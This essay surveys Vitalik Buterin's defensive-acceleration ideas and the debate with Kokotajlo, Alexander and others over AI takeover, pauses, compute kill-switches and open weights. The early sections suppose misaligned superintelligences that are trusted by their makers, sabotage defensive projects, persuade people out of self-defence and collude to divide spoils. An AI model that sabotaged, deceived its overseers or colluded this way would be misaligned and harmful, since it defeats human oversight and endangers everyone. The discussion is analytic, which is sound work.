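Buterin argued that defense also requires that some of the forces guarding cities and countries be outside Consensus-1's control, that it be unable to hack all their defenses at once, and that it be unable to talk people out of defending themselves. On hacking, he argued that if the scenario's 100 million superintelligent copies, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, cannot write secure code, superintelligence must be weaker than the scenario assumes. Against persuasion, he wanted people to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and only slightly less capable than the persuader. If time is short, he thought it might be enough to protect politicians, officials and programmers in key positions.

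Buterin did not claim that humans would win such a war cleanly. An AI that is already in a strong position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it. Deterring an AI this way is much easier than protecting everyone, but it works only if the AI values what it has and sees waiting as safer than attacking.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay with comments. He agreed with much of it, including that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, that longer timelines would help defenders, and that a rival company with a friendly AI could foil any particular attack. But he doubted that such a rival would exist. In his scenario, the first superintelligences are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers did not intend, but their makers and the US government trust them. They buy up, merge with or crush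 the competition. Only the hostile AIs are then left to build loyal assistants and protective devices, and they would sabotage the work.

Even if a friendly rival survived, Kokotajlo thought that being six months behind would probably be fatal. He would feel better if several companies were within three months of the lead, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. He also pointed out that securing France's power grid against hackers would not save France from an army of robots built by the American and Chinese economies.

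In the discussion, Tom Davidson was less worried about six months, because building physical infrastructure on that scale takes years. To test for sabotage, he proposed that a company's staff ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own 50, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo replied that OpenAI already neglects reforms that outside experts would recommend, and that people disagree about whether this proves bad intent. Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned AIs might join forces against humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't make a deal with humans and inform on the others.

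Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, challenged the general hope that defensive AI will keep up with offense. He asked, if this happens naturally, where is the AI that talks people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots, and why did nobody build it beforehand? It is fair to ask the same about Buterin's loyal assistant, since a technology can be possible for years before anyone has a reason to supply it.

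Kokotajlo's reply is a good answer to Buterin's claim that both sides would have powerful AI, because in Kokotajlo's scenario there is soon only one side. Buterin's main conclusion still holds, though. He called the leading AI's power over everyone else a "knob" that people can turn, and Kokotajlo agreed that relying on a single dominant AI is a bad plan. But Buterin has not shown how anyone would turn the knob in time. Kokotajlo asked him for an alternative scenario of three to five pages, which would be a useful test because Buterin would have to say who builds the defenses, in what year, and with whose AI.

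### How a small lead grows

In 2024, Buterin told Wiblin that his hope for a world of many AIs under many owners had a weakness, because even a small lead might be decisive. If all AIs grow exponentially, the ratio between any two of them stays the same, but if they grow faster than that, the leader's advantage increases. In the worst case, someone makes a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by a hundred, and can then find all the other improvements first.

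A simple equation shows the effect. Let x be an AI's capability. Under exponential growth, dx/dt = x, so an AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. Under dx/dt = x², it improves four times as fast. An AI that starts at x₀ then reaches x₀ / (1 − x₀t) at time t. Here are two rivals that start 10% apart:

| Time | Leader | Rival | Leader's capability as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
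| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The formula makes the leader infinitely capable just after t = 0.9, but shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments would slow a real AI long before that.

The rival always reaches each level about 0.09 time units after the leader, but the leader can do more and more in that time. This is why Kokotajlo could worry about a lead of only six months, and why Buterin wants AI technology to spread. If copying halved the rival's delay, the rival would be at about 18 when the leader reached 110, and the gap would be sixfold instead of elevenfold.

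Better defenses help less than one might expect. Suppose defending is so much easier than attacking that the rival stays safe until the leader is 20 times as capable. Under this equation, the leader passes that mark at about t = 0.904, just after the last row of the table. Under exponential growth, the leader would never pass it. Buterin's program therefore depends heavily on AI not improving this explosively, or on people keeping the leaders close together if it does.

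### Merging with AI

Buterin's long-run answer is for humans to become superintelligent themselves. In 2023 he argued that someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, unless a world government can stop every small group with a few computers from doing so. Humans working with hand-held tools could not keep up with it. Even if that AI were kind and no dictator controlled it, people would have no real say in the future.

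He imagines a gradual path to people merging with AI and uploading themselves. Programmers would first build better tools for working with AI by keyboard and mouse, then add eye tracking and some brain scanning, and then move to brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a computer. He wants the designs to be open source because the hardware would read people's minds, and he doesn't want Microsoft, Google or Huawei to control it. He is not sure of this route and thinks researchers should explore perhaps ten routes at once.

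Wiblin thought merging humans with AI was a false hope, because dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years and brain-computer interfaces would take longer. He also doubted that a merged human would be any use. Someone who wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would not build an airplane around a bird, because the bird would only slow it down. Competing companies and countries would likewise drop the human part and use pure AI. Keeping the human in would mean banning pure AI, which he called "a heavy lift".

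Buterin answered that flight, unlike intelligence, is easy to specify. Engineers can improve an airplane with almost no knowledge of society, but success in the world depends a lot on politics, and the economist Robin Hanson has argued that humans evolved their intelligence largely to outmaneuver one another. Developers also already base AI on humans, since they train it on huge amounts of text and video that people made.

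That last reply shows that AI has needed humans to get started, but not that it will keep needing them. Buterin more or less granted this when he asked what competition would do in the long run. He brought up Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which uploaded people multiply until they have no slack left for leisure, and he feared that such competition might eventually favor less and less conscious minds. He said that if he lived in that world, he might leave on a spacecraft at 99% of the speed of light.

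He had no direct answer to the problem of timing, but he suggested how merging humans with AI might win political support. A brain-computer industry backed by billions of dollars would have its own reasons to argue that AI separate from humans is the dangerous kind. If the industry developed before pure AI did, a ban on pure AI might be easier to pass.

Wiblin also wondered whether dependence would be so bad. He had enjoyed his childhood without understanding what the adults around him were doing, and could imagine enjoying living that way again. Buterin pointed to people who have made more than ten million dollars and keep working. Wiblin suspected that such people are overrepresented in the news and that many others would be happy with a quiet life. Buterin agreed that people differ on this.

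## How to slow dangerous AI without giving one authority control

Air filters, secure software and brain-computer interfaces take years to build, so Buterin's program may need someone to slow AI down in the meantime. Most plans for doing so would let a government or an international body stop other people's work, and Buterin fears what it would do with that power.

### What rulers could do with AI

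In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin gave the example of Russia, where the authorities can now let a protest go ahead, use cameras and facial recognition to identify who attended and who led it, and knock on those people's doors at two in the morning, days or weeks later. He believed Russian forces did the same in parts of Ukraine they occupied in March 2022, where some of the people they identified ended up in torture rooms. Crowds get much of their protection from numbers, because police can't arrest everyone at once, but with a list of names police can spread the arrests over a month.

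Automated armies would remove another limit on a dictator's power, because drones would carry out orders that soldiers and police sometimes refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, the commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Wiblin suspected that this fear drives the dispute over AI more than the technical arguments do. He thought many people who were debating whether an AI would deceive its makers really disagreed about whether to trust authority. He was inclined to see some centralization as worrying but perhaps the lesser of two evils. He traced this to growing up in Australia, where his parents, his school and the government made mistakes but meant no harm. Buterin replied that he came from Russia.

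Buterin also rejected the idea that only libertarians worry about giving one authority control. Many countries ban American technology partly because they fear American spying. People who would accept their own government ruling the world might object to a ruler chosen at random from the major powers.

Wiblin hoped that people who fear both rogue AI and tyranny, but rank them differently, could agree on more than they realize. They can agree on measures that reduce both dangers, such as secure software. Their ranking still matters for measures that reduce one danger but increase the other, such as central control of AI.

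### One AI or many

The main argument for putting the most powerful AI under one authority is that the authority could switch it off. Central control would also end a race in which several countries and corporations each believe that the winner will take over the world. Wiblin added that governments might feel less pressure to put AI into their armies.

Buterin described a milder version called the "pivotal act", in which people build a superintelligent AI that does one thing and then disappears. The AI might develop all the defenses in his program and burn every chip farm, giving humanity a couple more decades. Supporters think such an AI would be easier to build and agree on than one that governs permanently.

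Buterin uses the term "polytheistic AI" for a world where every country, and perhaps every company and person, has an AI, and none can dominate the rest. He thought all political experience before superintelligence favored this arrangement, but he doubted it would last because a small lead might keep growing.

Wiblin pointed out that AI may become centralized even if nobody plans it. A large company or a government will probably build the first superhuman AI, and neither has much reason to share it. Buterin agreed that the current course could lead to the same tyranny as nationalizing AI.

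Enforcing a pause would probably take inspectors, a register of chips and the power to shut down data centers. Officials could use the same powers against an opposition party or a rival country's industry. Buterin said people want an assurance that nobody will use AI safety "as a lever to do other things". Nuclear inspectors have intrusive powers too, but governments have kept those powers tightly focused on nuclear weapons. Powers over AI would be harder to limit in this way, since the chips that train a dangerous model can also help to design medicines. Wiblin admitted that he couldn't think of a policy that would improve safety and also satisfy people who trust no authority.

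### Modest rules in 2024

Buterin suggested to Wiblin that regulators exempt any model that runs on ordinary consumer hardware. People like running models themselves because no company can withdraw or change them, their data stays private, and they can adapt the model to their own work. Very few people could run the largest models themselves, so exempting the small ones would preserve most of the benefit. Officials he had met in London liked the idea of varying rules by scale, but he did not expect it to win over companies building the largest models.

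The exemption for consumer hardware gets harder to defend over time. Buterin later estimated that a laptop can probably do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier. If regulators define consumer hardware as whatever people are buying that year, the exemption could cover today's most powerful models by about 2031. If they set the limit at today's laptops, they will eventually have to regulate ordinary laptops.

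Buterin also wanted to keep the scope of AI safety narrow. He thought countries had accepted the United Nations partly because it was weak and did not try to settle every human rights dispute. As a warning, he cited Google's Gemini, which had drawn German soldiers of 1943 as ethnically diverse. He thought episodes like this had turned many people against the whole idea of safety.

Finally, Buterin saw merit in the British government's approach of learning to evaluate models before regulating them much. A government that acts too early may have less public support when a real danger appears. But waiting works only if a clear warning comes in time, and Buterin said nobody knew whether one would. AI agents were hacking companies by July 2026, which is a reasonable candidate for such a warning. A government that recognizes the warning still needs a way to act on it.

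### Lawsuits and a switch

Buterin's 2023 essay did little to explain how to slow AI down, beyond asking people not to build risky kinds of superintelligence. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he called this the most compelling criticism he had received and described what he would support if superintelligence might be only five years away.

Buterin was wary of rules written around current technology. California's SB-1047 bill would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. But by his figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek had since trained a leading model for $6 million. He also expected governments to exempt their own armed forces, which he thought were the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence.

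Buterin would therefore start with legal liability, which lets people sue over the harm an AI does. He preferred to make users liable because they decide how to use the AI. Users who might have to pay for an AI's actions will want one that keeps responding to instructions. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider letting people sue deployers, the companies that offer AI as a service, and the developers who build it. He described this as a kind of tax on control, since a company that controls its AI would have to use some of that control to protect the public. He also suggested making owners liable for any equipment a rogue AI takes over, which would give owners a reason to secure it.

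But courts can't collect more than a defendant owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of doing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion. No one could sue at all after a disaster that killed everyone. Making the owners of hacked equipment pay would also be hard on the hospitals with old software that most need help. So liability is better suited to moderate harms than to the catastrophes that worry Buterin most.

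If liability was not enough, Buterin wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. He thought a year in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

Under Buterin's proposal, manufacturers would put a secure chip in new industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. Each week, three international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military, would each sign a digital message allowing the hardware to run for another week. The chip would stop the hardware if any of the three signatures was missing. The message would not name a particular machine, so the bodies could not allow one country's machines to run without allowing everyone else's.

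The signers might still pass the signatures secretly to a favored army. Buterin's optional safeguard would prevent this by making the chip require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where anyone could copy them.

This makes the switch much less useful to a dictator, who would usually want to disable his enemies' machines and keep his own. But since all three bodies have to sign, any one of them could stop the world's industrial AI, or threaten to. A shutdown could also happen by accident. If each body independently misses one week in a thousand, there is about a 14% chance of a shutdown in any given year. Requiring only two signatures would reduce both problems, but a pause would then need two bodies to agree to it.

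Governments could also cheat. The chip would not affect machines already in use, and a country that makes its own hardware could leave the chip out of some of it. A deeper pause would give a cheating government a larger advantage. If it secretly kept 1% of the world's computing power on machines without the chip, it would have about half of what remained after a pause cut everyone else's by 99%, compared with about 9% after a 90% cut. Buterin proposed random inspections, but governments would have to agree to let inspectors into military data centers.

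Coinlive quoted a critic who called the plan naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it was a "daunting task" but said nearly every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult.

Buterin still preferred a pause that applied to everyone over export controls, which he said reflect a philosophy of trusting "our side, but not the other side". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that the United States should race to a decisive advantage and then more or less force China to accept limits. Buterin thought this could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control.

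### The quarrel over Plan C

In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, one of the people behind "AI 2027", defended Plan C, a less aggressive strategy that also relies on getting ahead. It is a fallback in case the world fails to agree on his first choice, Plan A, which is a worldwide pause on AI, preferably for decades. Under Plan C, the leading companies that take the danger seriously would agree to pause together for as long as their lead over the next company lasts. They would spend that time making their AI safe and release it just before the others catch up.

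Alexander calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better if the race continues. In that case, a lead of two or six months is all the time people have, and they can use it well or badly. He wants the companies to wait until the last moment so that researchers could use nearly superintelligent AIs to help with the work.

He was objecting to people who want safety-minded companies to stop now, and their employees to resign, whatever anyone else does. He called this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He thought it would give up the chance of carrying out Plan C while doing little or nothing to make a global pause more likely.

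Buterin answered Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA* by citing an earlier essay in which Alexander urged people to rely on "asymmetric weapons", such as logical debate, which help people more when they are right. Violence is a symmetric weapon because it works equally well for anyone. The lead in AI that Plan C relies on is also symmetric, since it is just as useful to a company with bad intentions.

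Buterin compared Plan C with a jingoistic post by an American technology entrepreneur. He admitted that Alexander's tone was much wiser, but wrote that the two plans "amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, people who consider themselves the good side speed up to be ahead when AI becomes dangerous. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also warned that if several groups followed Plan C, each might treat the others' faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat.

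Buterin overstates the similarity between Plan C and a race for dominance, since Plan C includes a pause. But the pause comes only at the end. Until then, rivals can't easily tell whether a company intends to stop, because it will be buying chips and training larger models either way. Alexander says someone has to make sure the companies use their lead for safety when the time comes. Plan C depends on finding a way to ensure this that rivals would believe.

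Alexander replied that he favors bargaining, and accepts that the careful companies might fail to pause. But if bargaining fails, he would not ask the better side to surrender, just as he would not tell good people to desert the Ukrainian army or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace (2026) quoted this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and offered other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped one of these militias should reward the other or arrest it too.

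Ukraine's army does not risk killing everyone, including Ukrainians, but a careful AI company might. Which comparison fits better therefore depends on how much safer the careful company is. Suppose a careless company's superintelligence has a 60% chance of causing catastrophe, a careful company's has a 20% chance, and each company is equally likely to build it first. The overall risk is 40%. If the careful company quits and the race continues, the risk rises to 60%. Suppose also that a global pause would reduce the risk to 10%, but can happen only if the careful company quits. Quitting then lowers the risk only if it makes a pause more than 40% likely. If the careful company's AI instead had a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, quitting would lower the risk if it made a pause more than 10% likely.

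The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that much of humanity's chance of survival depends on Plan C. But in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he expected, though he was unsure, that reasonable calls to stop would also help Plan C (Mowshowitz, 2026). Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thought Alexander had attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, one company stops work on more capable models, moves staff to safety research and products, and starts training again if nobody follows. The company would risk part of its lead but show its rivals that it is willing to stop.

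The available lead may be very short. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) argued that Anthropic is already following a strategy much like Plan C and will probably end up with a lead of less than a month.

### Publishing a model or splitting it up

Buterin's alternative would reduce the lead further. He wants defensive AI tools distributed so widely that no organization has a decisive advantage. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reported that he would combine this with cryptographic checks, international oversight and open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. He sympathizes with laboratories in China and elsewhere that release such models. Without these models, he argues, most countries would depend on a few firms whose plans for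 sharing the wealth give foreigners no enforceable claim.

Alexander's plan needs the careful companies to be far ahead, while Buterin's needs everyone to stay close together, so the success of either plan would make the other harder to carry out.

Publishing a model has serious risks because nobody can recall it afterward, and users can retrain it to do things its developers tried to prevent. A lead for closed models can also help defenders, as it did when Anthropic and OpenAI warned of the weaknesses in cryptography before attackers had the same tools. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, expected AI to gain other abilities that nobody had considered, and thought some could be terrifying, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead.

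Buterin also suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights between jurisdictions. If running the model required every part, no company or country could use it alone, and any of them could stop it by withholding its part. The drawback, as with the three signatures, is that any one participant can block everyone else. The sandbox also works only if nobody has kept a complete copy, so the partners would have to watch the company that trained the model, which would once have had all the weights.

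Buterin's proposals for open weights and a sandbox would have to apply to different models, because a published model can't be usefully split between the two. Open weights might suit fairly safe models, and the sandbox might suit the others. Whoever decided which models belong in each group would have considerable power.

### The Anthropic withdrawal

In June 2026, the US government used a simpler method, export controls. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in the law and national security publication Lawfare, described the result as a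 licensing system in practice.

The government's ability to withdraw two leading models for 19 days may offer some comfort to people who fear dangerous AI. But withdrawing a model from customers does not by itself stop a company from using it internally or training the next one. People who fear governments can point out that a single department in one country acted against one company. Buterin's switch would also have stopped Anthropic's competitors and any military hardware that contained the chip. Alexander's plan relies on careful companies choosing when to release their AI, but in June the government overruled one of them. If the two models had been open-weight, the government could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.
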